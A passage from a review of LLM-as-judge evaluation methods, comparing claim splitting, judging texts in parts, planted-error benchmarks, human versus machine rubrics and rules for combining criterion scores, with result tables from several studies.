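|---|---|---|
| The criteria | The whole text, one quality at a time | A fault that no criterion covers |
| The answer | Whether the evidence supports each claim | Anything the answer leaves out |
| The reference | Whether the answer covers each point | False claims added to a complete answer |
| The text | Each passage or step | A fault that shows only across the whole text |

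### Splitting the answer or the reference

Xinran Zhang's *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* provides the most direct comparison. An undivided rubric beat claim-by-claim checking on one dataset, and splitting the reference beat both.

The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. It decides whether the reference supports the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct answer that leaves out part of the reference counts as partly supported. Zhang compared four prompts, each of which takes a single call:

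- To split the answer, the judge lists the claims in it and checks each one against the reference.
- With the undivided rubric, the judge considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together, and the prompt tells it not to list claims.
- To split the reference, the judge lists its claims and checks whether the answer covers each one.
- The fourth prompt asks for both lists and both checks.

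The labels come from how Zhang built the answers, not from human raters. Each of the three datasets has 200 questions with two answers each. One answer to each question is an exact copy of the reference and is labeled fully supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the other answer is usually one of those misconceptions and is labeled unsupported. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists. In both, the other answer contains only the first half of the correct answers and is labeled partly supported.

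The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels. Each cell lists the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, in that order.

| Dataset | Split the answer | Undivided rubric | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 97.5 / 97.8 / 96.3 | 97.0 / 96.8 / 93.0 | 98.5 / 97.3 / 95.5 | 98.0 / 98.0 / 96.8 |
| ASQA | 77.8 / 56.5 / 55.0 | 85.0 / 72.0 / 69.8 | 97.5 / 93.3 / 86.8 | 90.0 / 80.3 / 75.5 |
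| QAMPARI | 97.5 / 92.8 / 95.3 | 99.3 / 99.8 / 99.3 | 99.5 / 99.5 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.8 / 99.3 |

On ASQA, every judge did better with the undivided rubric than when it split the answer. This includes a fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Zhang tested with only those two prompts. For the other three, splitting the reference scored 12.5 to 21 points higher than the rubric. When they split the answer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite scored barely above the 50% that a judge would get by calling every answer fully supported. They recognised only 16% and 12.5% of the incomplete answers, compared with 87% and 74.5% when they split the reference.

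For example, one ASQA question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began on 26 October 1928, while the incomplete answer gives only the first date. When Opus 4.6 split the answer into claims, it rated the answer fully supported. The date is correct, and checking the answer's claims can't reveal that the arch is missing. When Opus split the reference instead, the claims to check included the arch, and it rated the answer partly supported.

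The wording of the prompts could explain some of the gap, since the rubric mentions completeness and the main answer-splitting prompt does not. Zhang tried another version of the splitting prompt that asks the judge to focus on accuracy and completeness. On a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Opus still scored 78% with it, compared with 88–94% for three wordings of the rubric. Asking for completeness doesn't help much if the procedure examines only what the answer contains.

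LLM judges showed a similar pattern on radiology reports in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026). They found most of the false findings that researchers had planted, but undercounted missing findings whenever a report omitted more than one.

On TruthfulQA, the fault is in the answer, and splitting the answer did slightly better than the rubric for all four judges. The gaps ranged from 0.5 to 3.3 points and were statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. For example, one question is about which side of the road you have to drive on. According to the reference, it depends on the country, while the wrong answer is "the right side". Opus labelled this answer partly supported when it used the rubric, but correctly labelled it unsupported when it split the answer.

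On ASQA, splitting both the answer and the reference scored 7.5 to 13 points below splitting the reference alone. It also used 71–74% more tokens than the rubric, while splitting the reference alone used 28–29% more. Splitting both ought to combine the strengths of the two methods, and the main reason to do it is to catch false additions in complete answers, the fault a judge is most likely to miss when it splits only the reference. The datasets contain no such answers, so the study doesn't test that benefit.

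### A looser standard reverses the order

Splitting the reference also had an advantage on ASQA because it closely matches how Zhang made the labels. An answer was labelled partly supported when it left out half of the correct answers, and the judge goes through the reference looking for points the answer leaves out. A high score shows that the judge applies this strict standard well, but not that the standard is right.

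To examine this, Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand, judging only whether each was factually correct. The new labels matched the constructed ones on 51. The other nine were all incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered fully supported. In one, the question was when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The answer gives the right date, but the reference also covers the amendment's earlier passage. The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts matched each set of labels.

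| Judge | Labels | Split the answer | Undivided rubric | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| | Zhang's own | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| | Zhang's own | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| | Zhang's own | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The order of the three methods reverses for every judge, although the verdicts are the same in both cases. The differences are small, with splitting the answer and using the rubric never more than two answers apart. Zhang, the only annotator, does not claim to have labelled the answers without knowing the constructed labels. The check is therefore weak evidence for ranking the methods, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on whether omissions count as faults.

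Zhang's own standard also varied. When labeling by hand, Zhang accepted incomplete answers on ASQA but agreed with the strict labels on all 20 QAMPARI answers, half of which were shortened lists. The distinction is natural, since someone who asks when construction of a bridge began probably wants one date, while someone who asks for a list may need all of it. A developer has to decide which case applies before choosing what to split.

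Splitting the reference can also make judges too strict. In a further test, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote their own answers to 50 ASQA questions. Judges that split the reference accepted only 19–36% of these answers as complete. Nobody checked whether the answers were complete, so some of the rejections may have been correct. The shortened versions of the answers were also unreliable, because 25 of the 100 were the full answer with an extra full stop.

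All of Zhang's prompts use a single call, so the results do not cover systems that list the claims in one call and look up evidence for each in another. The fully supported answers are also easier to judge than real ones, because a judge only needs to notice that the answer and reference are identical.

### Judging a long text in parts

A judge may also stop listing faults in a long text well before it has found them all. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, had three models mark the errors in translations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists of errors averaged about 300 tokens per document when it marked each document whole, and totalled about 1,000 when it marked the same documents a few sentences at a time.

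One remedy for long translations is to show the judge the full source and the full translation, but have it mark the errors in only one sentence per call. The number of errors marked then stayed much steadier as the texts grew longer. On long documents, the marked errors also overlapped more with those that people had marked, and the judges ranked translation systems more accurately.

Domhan and Zhu point out that this method can't penalise a translation that omits a whole sentence. The judge goes through the translation, and the missing sentence is not in it. Splitting an answer into claims has the same limitation. Going through the source one sentence at a time should reveal the omission.

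Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested the same idea on research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write long reports with citations. Their benchmark, REFLECT, contains 472 pairs of a sound version and a faulty one. Of these, 140 have an error in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the final report. They made each pair in four stages:

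1. They chose one of 17 types of error and a step or passage to edit, and checked that it did not already contain that error.
2. A language model rewrote only that step or passage, adding the error while keeping the text fluent.
3. Automatic filters removed malformed pairs and pairs with no real change.
4. Two annotators checked that the edited version contained the error, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. Their kappa was 0.86.

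Some edits are subtle. One changes "selenate" to "selenite" in a report on fertilising crops, and another swaps two citation numbers. A third changes a record of an agent's searches for dark matter results, so that the agent returns to the experiment it has already covered instead of moving on to a second one.

The judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds only if the sound one gets the higher score. Among 14 models that judged whole records or reports, GPT-OSS-120B had the highest success rate on reasoning errors (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest on tool errors (54.5%) and report errors (47.5%).

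Wang, He and colleagues then had four of the models judge one step or passage at a time. They also varied whether the judge gave one overall score or scored several criteria, so splitting the text can be compared with splitting the criteria. The table shows success rates for three of the models. The figures for research records appear to cover only the 140 reasoning errors.

| Judge | Whole text, one score | Whole text, several criteria | In parts, one score | In parts, several criteria |
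|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Research records* | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 21.4% |
| *Final reports* | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |

On research records, splitting the text accounts for almost all of the improvement. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 22.9% to 56.4% when it judged single steps, and using separate criteria did not raise it further. On final reports, GPT-5.4 gained 3 points from judging passages, 6 from using criteria and 23 from doing both. Criteria probably help here because a passage with a wrong citation still reads well, so a judge that gives it one overall score may overlook the error unless a criterion covers the evidence.

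Judging in parts was better at finding repetitive searches, evidence the agent had left out, poor wording and incomplete coverage. Judging the whole text was better at finding shallow reflection, in which an agent restates its task or findings without working out what is still missing, and passages that drift off topic, which can look good until the judge considers the report's purpose.

The result for incomplete coverage need not conflict with the finding that a judge can't see an omission by looking at what is there, because the omissions in REFLECT leave traces in the text. In one example, the edit shortens a paragraph on how a financial model combines market data with an investor's views to a vague summary, and a judge can notice that the summary is thin. If the edit had removed a whole section, there would be no passage to mark down.

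*AgentRx* (2026) splits the question instead of the text. To diagnose why an agent failed, the judge either names the decisive step and the type of failure in one call, or finds the step first and then classifies the failure. Using two stages often made the classification more accurate but sometimes made the judge worse at finding the step.

### What counts as a success in REFLECT

A judge that picked one version of each pair at random would succeed about half the time. Most of the whole-text results in *Time to REFLECT* fall below that, almost certainly because the scoring rule counts it as a failure when a judge gives both versions the same score.

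Qwen3-32B is the clearest example of this. It succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, while random choices without ties would have succeeded on about 70. It is far more likely to have given both versions the same score nearly every time than to have preferred the faulty version every time. Ties would not be surprising, because the two records differ in only one step and the judge scores each as a whole number from 1 to 10.

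Some of these ties are also reasonable. One planted error changes "admits" to "admit" in a sentence about differential equations. A judge that gives a long report 8 out of 10 with or without this slip has not obviously made a mistake.

The paper does not report how often the judges tied, so the size of the improvement from judging in parts is uncertain. If ties count as half a success, GPT-5.4's result could be anywhere from 22.9% (no ties) to 61.4% (all failures were ties) for whole records, and from 56.4% to 78.2% for single steps. Judging in parts could therefore raise the result by as much as 55 points or lower it by as much as 5.

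An improvement still seems likely. It would disappear only if GPT-5.4 preferred the faulty version in at least a third of the pairs when judging single steps, but almost never when judging whole records. The strict rule also makes sense for some uses, because a tie doesn't help a developer who wants a judge to choose the better of two reports. But a success rate alone doesn't distinguish a judge that can't tell two reports apart on a ten-point scale from one that prefers the worse report.

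The comparison may also make judging in parts look easier than it is in practice. In the step-by-step prompts, the judge sees the earlier steps and scores one candidate step. The paper does not specify whether the judge scored every step in a record or only the edited one. If it scored only the edited one, the researchers had already located the error for the judge.

A developer checking a new record has to judge every step, and false alarms add up across the steps, as they do across the items of a checklist. REFLECT does not measure this because it only tests whether one version scores higher than the other.

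### The limits of planted errors

Both studies use constructed labels, which come from how researchers built the test items. These labels show exactly what a judge should notice, and they are inexpensive to produce. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses language models to make texts worse in controlled ways, then uses the degraded texts to test automatic measures of quality. On question answering, the findings closely matched those from human ratings, with correlations above 0.9. The match was weaker for Hausa, Zulu and Xhosa, possibly because the model was less reliable at degrading text in those languages.

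Tests with planted errors can still overrate a judge unless researchers also test it on the sound originals. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrates this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk, using 100 sound records and 300 with one planted fault each. Four of the six fault types, such as giving a refund without checking the customer's eligibility, leave the final reply to the customer unchanged.

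A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It could not have detected any of them, since it saw exactly the same text for the sound originals. It was simply flagging many replies, sound or not. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty records flagged} - \text{share of their sound originals flagged}$$

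When Qwen2.5-14B saw only the reply, $\Delta$ was 0 on the hidden faults. When it saw the whole record and was told to check each step, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 sound records, so $\Delta$ was 1. Access to the steps explains only part of the improvement, because $\Delta$ was 0.69 when the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply.

The step-checking judge missed most faults of one type, in which the final reply includes an invented promise, such as the cancellation of a subscription that the record never mentions. It flagged one of the four invented sentences, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 records. It often went through the procedure correctly and then accepted the reply without comparing it with the record.

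A judge that catches planted errors may still miss an agent's own mistakes. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B run the support desk for 60 conversations. A rule-based checker found faults in 13, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops, but it flagged only 6 of these 13. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution, which none of the planted faults did. Thirteen conversations are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that an agent can fail in a way the test's designer did not anticipate.

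Constructed labels can also be wrong about individual texts. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tests judges on answers that models write from source passages, after an attempt to induce a particular false claim. A model may avoid that claim but make a different mistake. If the judge flags that mistake, its verdict counts as a false alarm under the automatic label. The judge can also flag a faulty answer for the wrong reason and still get credit. Human reviewers found such cases when they checked 88 verdicts against the original passages.

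## Who writes the criteria, and how are the results combined?

Splitting a judgement requires someone to write down criteria, so a gain that seems to come from splitting may come from the criteria. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested the two separately. They created 12 fictional cloud-computing accounts, planted two security problems in each, and prepared 72 inspection reports, of which 24 were correct and 48 had one flaw, such as omitting a problem or inventing one. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, saw an inventory of the account and one report. The table shows the share of correct reports it passed.

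| Format | Six hand-written checks | Twelve machine-written checks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no checklist, all must pass | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| One paragraph, one verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored from 1 to 5, all must reach 4 | 95.8% | 8.3% |

Every combination in the table caught all the flawed reports. Changing the content of the checks moved the pass rate by about 90 points, while splitting the hand-written paragraph into separate questions moved it by 2. Without any criteria, Sonnet passed every correct report but also every report that left out a planted problem. Replacing Sonnet with a smaller or larger Claude model changed the checklist results by only a few points.

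Nearly all the machine-written checks that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable public access. The hand-written checks had an advantage, though, because their author knew which problems the researchers had planted, while Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote the others, saw only the inventories. After Opus had seen 36 labelled reports, its revised checks passed 75% of correct reports in the eight accounts whose labels it had not seen. They also caught all 12 reports that omitted a problem the hand-written checks did not anticipate, while the hand-written checks caught none. The information available to the writer seems to have mattered more than whether the writer was a person or a machine.

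### The same test on human labels

Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment on two public datasets with human labels. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, and RAGTruth contains answers and summaries that models wrote from source texts. Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset, in order of importance, and a text had to pass all of them. Each cell gives the share of sound texts that the judge passed, then the share of faulty texts it caught.

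| Criteria | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| None, one overall verdict | 91.1% / 76.0% | 80.6% / 88.1% |
| First 3 checks | 86.3% / 77.4% | 77.5% / 92.5% |
| First 6 checks | 79.5% / 80.8% | 55.6% / 96.2% |
| All 10 checks | 76.7% / 83.6% | 41.2% / 95.0% |

The longer checklists caught somewhat more faults but rejected many more texts that had no faults. Replacing one overall verdict with ten checks lowered balanced accuracy from 84% to 80% on SummEdits and from 84% to 68% on RAGTruth.

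On RAGTruth, the format of the checks also affected the results. The judge passed 41.2% of the sound texts when all ten checks had to pass, and 75.0% when it read the same checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict. One answer explained that Oracle has two chief executives because its founder had stepped down and named two successors. Human annotators accepted this answer, but the checklist failed it for drawing a conclusion that the source did not directly support. A judge giving a single verdict can pass a text despite a minor doubt like this.

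### Human criteria and a judge's own

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine criteria on 1,147 pairs of answers, using seven judges. Each judge chose the better answer with no criteria, with criteria it wrote itself, and with criteria from human experts. The table gives the accuracy of four of the judges; guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
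|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

For six of the seven judges, using their own criteria added less than 7 points, while switching to human criteria added another 22 to 28. Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0% with its own full set of criteria and 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria. Generating more machine criteria, or having the model refine them repeatedly, did not close the gap.

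The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers selected pairs that were hard to judge, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. One criterion that names the real requirement is especially useful for such pairs. Senior reviewers had also edited the human criteria, and the team had tested them on other model answers.

Machine-written criteria missed many requirements that people considered essential. Five methods of generating them recovered only 26–54% of the human criteria, and 54–76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human criteria reward asking for the rate, while the model's criteria reward assuming 3% and calculating a total.

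*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) argues that models are better at producing criteria than at choosing among them. The inspection reports fit this argument, because the machine-written checks covered the planted problems but also included requirements that did not belong. Criteria also depend on which model writes them. Chen, Han and colleagues cite evidence that one model's criteria are consistent with each other but differ considerably from another model's.

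### Finding the checks that do harm

If three checks reject the same report, counting rejections would give all three full credit for one result. Asgari and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result. Imagine adding the checks to an empty rubric one at a time, in random order. The first check that rejects the report decides the verdict and gets the credit. Averaging over all possible orders gives check $j$ the share

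$$\phi_j = \begin{cases} 1/|F| & \text{if check } j \text{ rejects the report} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $|F|$ is the number of checks that reject it. The share counts as credit if the report is flawed and as blame if it is correct. If checks A and B both reject a flawed report, each gets half a point of credit. If only check D rejects a correct report, D gets a full point of blame. A check that alone rejects a flawed report has a "unique catch", and deleting it would let that report pass.

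On a larger set with 36 correct reports, the blame for one machine-written rubric totalled 34 reports, compared with 1 for the hand-written rubric. The method can undervalue checks for rare faults, because a check gets no credit if the labelled reports do not include the fault it is meant to catch, however important that fault is.

The method also helped explain why asking a model to improve a rubric often made it worse. After Opus revised the hand-written checks over four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, mostly because Opus had added requirements for recommendations. Across 12 revision runs, the models deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had caught an error that no other check caught and only 2 had been blamed for failing good text. On SummEdits, a single round of revision lowered the share of sound summaries that passed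 from 78.4% to 54.9%. Revision did much less harm when the model could only delete or merge checks.

Testing the rubric on reports that the model had written itself did not reveal the problem, because the model had written its "good" reports to the same mistaken standard. The judge's verdicts matched the model's intended ones on at least 71 of 72 such reports, but the rubric rejected 94% of the real correct reports. Claude models wrote, revised and applied all the machine-written checks, so models from other developers might introduce different requirements.

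### When an official answer replaces the criteria

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) found that criteria added almost nothing when the judge had an official answer. The study used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and twelve judges (four models, each at three levels of reasoning effort). With the full rubric, which included the official answer where one existed, the choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Among the six cheaper judges, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. The six more expensive judges gave nearly the same scores.

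Lin then had the six cheaper judges regrade 12 of the questions with less guidance. Reliability here means the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges.

| What the judge received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the official answer, scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks. Judges still told good answers from bad on a maths question and one civics question, which they could work out themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread in scores between answers shrank to about a third of its previous size.

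Essays were an exception, with the six models' scores differing by at most 4% of full marks whatever guidance the judge had. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, so they could not test whether an official answer makes criteria unnecessary. The finding that it does rests mainly on five questions whose answers received clearly different scores. No person marked any of the answers, so the high reliability shows that the judges agree with one another but not whether their scores are right.

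These results are compatible with those on inspection reports, where the judge had an inventory of facts and still needed criteria. The inventory listed everything about an account without indicating what belonged in the report, whereas an official answer shows what a full answer contains. The judge needs such a standard, which either criteria or an official answer can provide.

### How errors travel through a combination rule

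Even with good criteria, the rule for combining results determines which of the judge's errors affect the verdict. Asgari and colleagues held the judge's answers to one machine-written rubric fixed and changed only the rule, from "all must pass" to "at most one No". The number of correct reports that passed rose from 2 of 36 (5.6%) to 25 of 36 (69.4%).

There are four main kinds of rule for combining the results. A weighted sum adds up the results and compares the total with a pass mark or another text's total. A majority rule takes the more common result. An "all must pass" rule rejects a text that fails any criterion. A rule with required conditions first checks the essential criteria, then lets strong results make up for weak ones only among the rest.

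Suppose a judge answers ten checks, is right on each 95% of the time, and makes independent errors. All ten answers will be right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The table shows how often each rule would pass a sound text and catch a text with exactly one fault.

| Rule | Sound texts passed | Texts with one fault caught |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must pass | 60% | 97% |
| At most one No | 91% | 35% |
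| Equally weighted sum with a pass mark of 80% | 99% | 7% |
| Majority | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| One required check, and at most two No answers on the other nine | 94% | 95% if the required check covers the fault, 10% if not |

A looser passing rule can improve the results of a bad rubric but worsen those of a good one. In one of the cloud accounts, the hand-written checks caught five flawed reports, but four of those reports failed only one check and would have passed under a rule of "at most one No".

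The assumption of 95% accuracy may be too high. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on 78.5% of individual criteria. When two judges give different verdicts, at least one is wrong, so their average accuracy cannot exceed about 89%. At that rate, ten independent answers would all be right less than a third of the time.

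In practice, judges' errors are not independent, and many go in the same direction. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that three judges were consistently stricter than human experts about whether a text met a criterion. On the learner essays in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 97–99.5% of the judges' errors were marks lower than the human mark. If every check is too strict, requiring all of them to pass compounds the error, and a weighted sum cannot average it out. Comparing two texts can cancel part of an error that affects both.

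*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can still influence the total unequally. Suppose a judge scores one criterion 0.9 when a text meets it and 0.1 when it doesn't, but scores another 0.6 when met and 0.4 when not. Meeting the first criterion then raises the total four times as much as meeting the second. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) adds that equal weights treat a judgement of tone as if it were as reliable as a check on length.

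Changing the weights of the criteria may matter little when the judge only has to pick a winner. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's answers fixed and tried four ways of weighting them. Accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 73.2% for one judge and between 71.3% and 73.3% for the other. Errors did more damage when the judge first chose which groups of criteria to check, because it missed every fault in any group it wrongly skipped. When faults were spread across several groups, one judge found all of them in 16.4% of texts this way, compared with 23.9% when it checked every criterion.

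If a rubric doesn't state how to combine the results, the judge has to choose a rule itself, and it may not follow a rule even when given one. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave six open models the exact results on five criteria for pairs of answers. The models were told to withhold a verdict whenever each answer was better on at least one criterion, but they still picked a winner in 9–81% of 1,345 such cases. Every choice that stayed the same after the answers swapped places favoured the answer that won on more criteria, although the prompt banned majority voting. Models that reasoned first broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. An ordinary program would never break it, which is one argument for a calculator like DnA-Eval's.

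Even a perfect rule for combining scores cannot correct scores that reflect someone else's opinion. In another test, Pan, Xia and colleagues predicted people's overall preferences from scores on separate criteria, using only cases where one answer scored at least as well as the other on every criterion. The predictions contradicted a person's preference 0.6% of the time when based on that person's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when based on the average scores of other raters.

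### Conditions that a high score cannot offset

Judges sometimes treat essential requirements as optional. In one RubricBench example, the human-written criteria required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it, then chose that answer because it explained the problem better.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, August 2026) proposes a rule to prevent this kind of trade. In its example, a chain of reasoning correctly names Qatar as the host of the 2022 World Cup, states that Qatar's capital is Dubai, and concludes that the answer is Dubai. The conclusion follows from the step before it, so a single quality score may be high even though the source documents contradict the answer.

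Their rule selects one answer from several that small models have given to the same question. For questions with source documents, it works as follows:

1. Start with the most common answer, and keep it if it appears word for word in the documents.
2. If it does not appear there, use the judge's preferred answer, provided that one does.
3. If neither appears, use a newly derived answer, provided that one does.
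4. Otherwise, keep the most common answer.

For arithmetic, an extra model call works out the answer and checks it. The rule uses that result if a program can read it, and otherwise keeps the most common answer. The table shows the share of questions each method answered correctly. The last column shows results on a small set of questions that the researchers used only after settling on the rule.

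| Method | Maths (500 questions) | Document questions (300) | Final test (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Most common answer | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge's choice | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Rule with required conditions | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

In the final test of 30 questions, the judge alone got 3 right, choosing the most common answer got 6, and the rule got 8. The rule kept the most common answer on 22 questions and never replaced a correct one with a wrong one. But its lead over the judge alone was not statistically significant on any of the three sets in an exact test. The maths result does not show that restricting the judge helps, because the arithmetic rule ignores the judge's preference and relies on a new solution.

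The condition for document questions is crude, because it rejects correct paraphrases and accepts wrong answers that the documents mention in another context. It still limits the damage from a weak judge, which can overrule the most common answer only when the documents contain the answer it chose and not the common one.

The same researchers also split the judgement into seven scores, including logic and factual support, and used them to train a model. A reasoning step's other scores could not make up for a low score on logic or factual support. The trained model did no better than one trained with an ordinary reward, and removing any one of the seven scores changed the results by at most one question in 100. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad blame the fact that the seven scores were still combined into a single number at the end. The result also shows that adding required conditions alone does not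 make a set of scores useful.

### Rubrics as graphs

Many rubrics contain rules about how criteria affect one another, such as "an unsafe answer can score at most 2". A judge that reads such a rule in a prompt may forget it or apply it at the wrong point. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, also from August, turn these rules into a program:

1. Before seeing any answers, a language model converts the rubric into a graph. Some points in the graph are criteria, and others are operations that convert scores, combine them, or apply a cap or veto.
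2. An automatic check rejects graphs with loops, missing inputs or incompatible types of data, and the model tries again.
3. The judge scores the answer on each criterion.
4. An ordinary program follows the graph and calculates the final score.

Suppose an answer gets 5 for factual accuracy and 4 for completeness but fails on safety. The graph could average the first two scores to get 4.5, then apply the cap and return 2. A plain average that counted the safety failure as 1 would return 3.3, because the two high scores would offset much of the failure.

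The main test used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, as the judge. Scores ran from 1 to 5, and the table shows how often the judge's score exactly matched the reference score on four datasets.

| Dataset | One overall score | Weighted sum | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGGen | 41.0% | 41.9% | 44.5% |
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 43.0% | 44.3% | 50.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 35.8% | 40.5% | 43.8% |
| SummEval, relevance only | 24.1% | 33.0% | 33.3% |

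The weighted sum and the graph used the same scores on the separate criteria, so the gains of 0.4 to 5.8 points between them come from how those scores were combined. This is stronger evidence for the combination rule than a comparison of two complete methods would be.

But the dependencies between criteria may not have produced the gain. The graph version also converts totals into whole-number scores differently, and exact agreement is sensitive to where the cutoffs between scores fall. The ranking of answers improved much less than exact agreement did. The graph's rank correlation with the reference scores was slightly lower than the weighted sum's on HelpSteer2 (0.427 against 0.446) and higher by 0.01 or less on the other three datasets. Running the graph without its caps and vetoes, but with the same conversion, would have separated the effect of the dependencies from that of the conversion.

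The graph method's advantage was also small when the judge chose between two answers. It picked the preferred answer in 80.6% of MT-Bench pairs and 83.6% of RubricBench pairs, compared with 79.9% and 83.4% for OpenRubric, another method that uses criteria. This is consistent with Qian and colleagues' finding that weighting had a small effect. The combination rule seems to matter more when a text must reach a fixed score than when it only has to score higher than another text.

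Results also varied with the judge. On HelpSteer2, the graph method matched the reference score 0.3 percentage points more often than the best other method when Qwen3.5-35B was the judge, but 1.0 percentage point less often when GLM-4.7 was. The automatic check can confirm only that a graph runs. Nobody reviewed whether each graph captured what its rubric meant, so a graph would apply a misread rule to every answer.

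## Do the separate scores explain the verdict?

Li and colleagues recommend DnA-Eval for its interpretability as well as its accuracy, because a person can read the criteria, weights and scores behind each verdict. Their claim combines three standards, and a method can meet one without meeting the others. A verdict is traceable if a person can work out how the recorded scores produced it. The criteria and weights are reasonable if sensible people would choose similar ones. The scores are valid if each measures the quality it is named for, so that a low fluency score means clumsy writing and not a wrong date.

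### Tracing a verdict

DnA-Eval's verdicts can be traced to the separate scores because a program calculates them from those scores. Each criterion contributes its weight times the gap between the two answers' scores. In the Sheldon example, relevance added 0.50 to the winner's lead and helpfulness added 0.20, while accuracy, creativity and detail reduced it by 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, leaving a lead of 0.25. If the gap on relevance had been one point instead of two, the answers would have tied.

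The calculation does not explain why the judge gave those scores. The losing answer broke a rule about its opening words, but none of the six criteria was about following instructions. The judge may have taken the points off under relevance and helpfulness because those were the closest criteria.

A verdict is harder to trace to the scores when the model writes both together. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare answers on five criteria, consider how much each criterion mattered, and then give an overall verdict, all in one call. They fitted formulas to predict the verdict from the five scores. The table shows how much of the variation in verdicts the best formula left unexplained.

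| Judge | Without a separate reasoning stage | With one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | Not tested |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

Some of this variation may be reasonable. The prompt let judges vary the weight of each criterion by type of question, and one formula for all questions can't capture that. The researchers also recorded "no preference" whenever a program could not extract a judge's answer, which adds noise. Even so, nobody could reconstruct most of DeepSeek's verdicts from its own scores.

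This problem does not show up in a leaderboard. After Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into ratings of whole systems, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in those ratings. A close match between criteria and overall ratings therefore does not show that the scores explain individual verdicts.

### Written reasons can omit the cause

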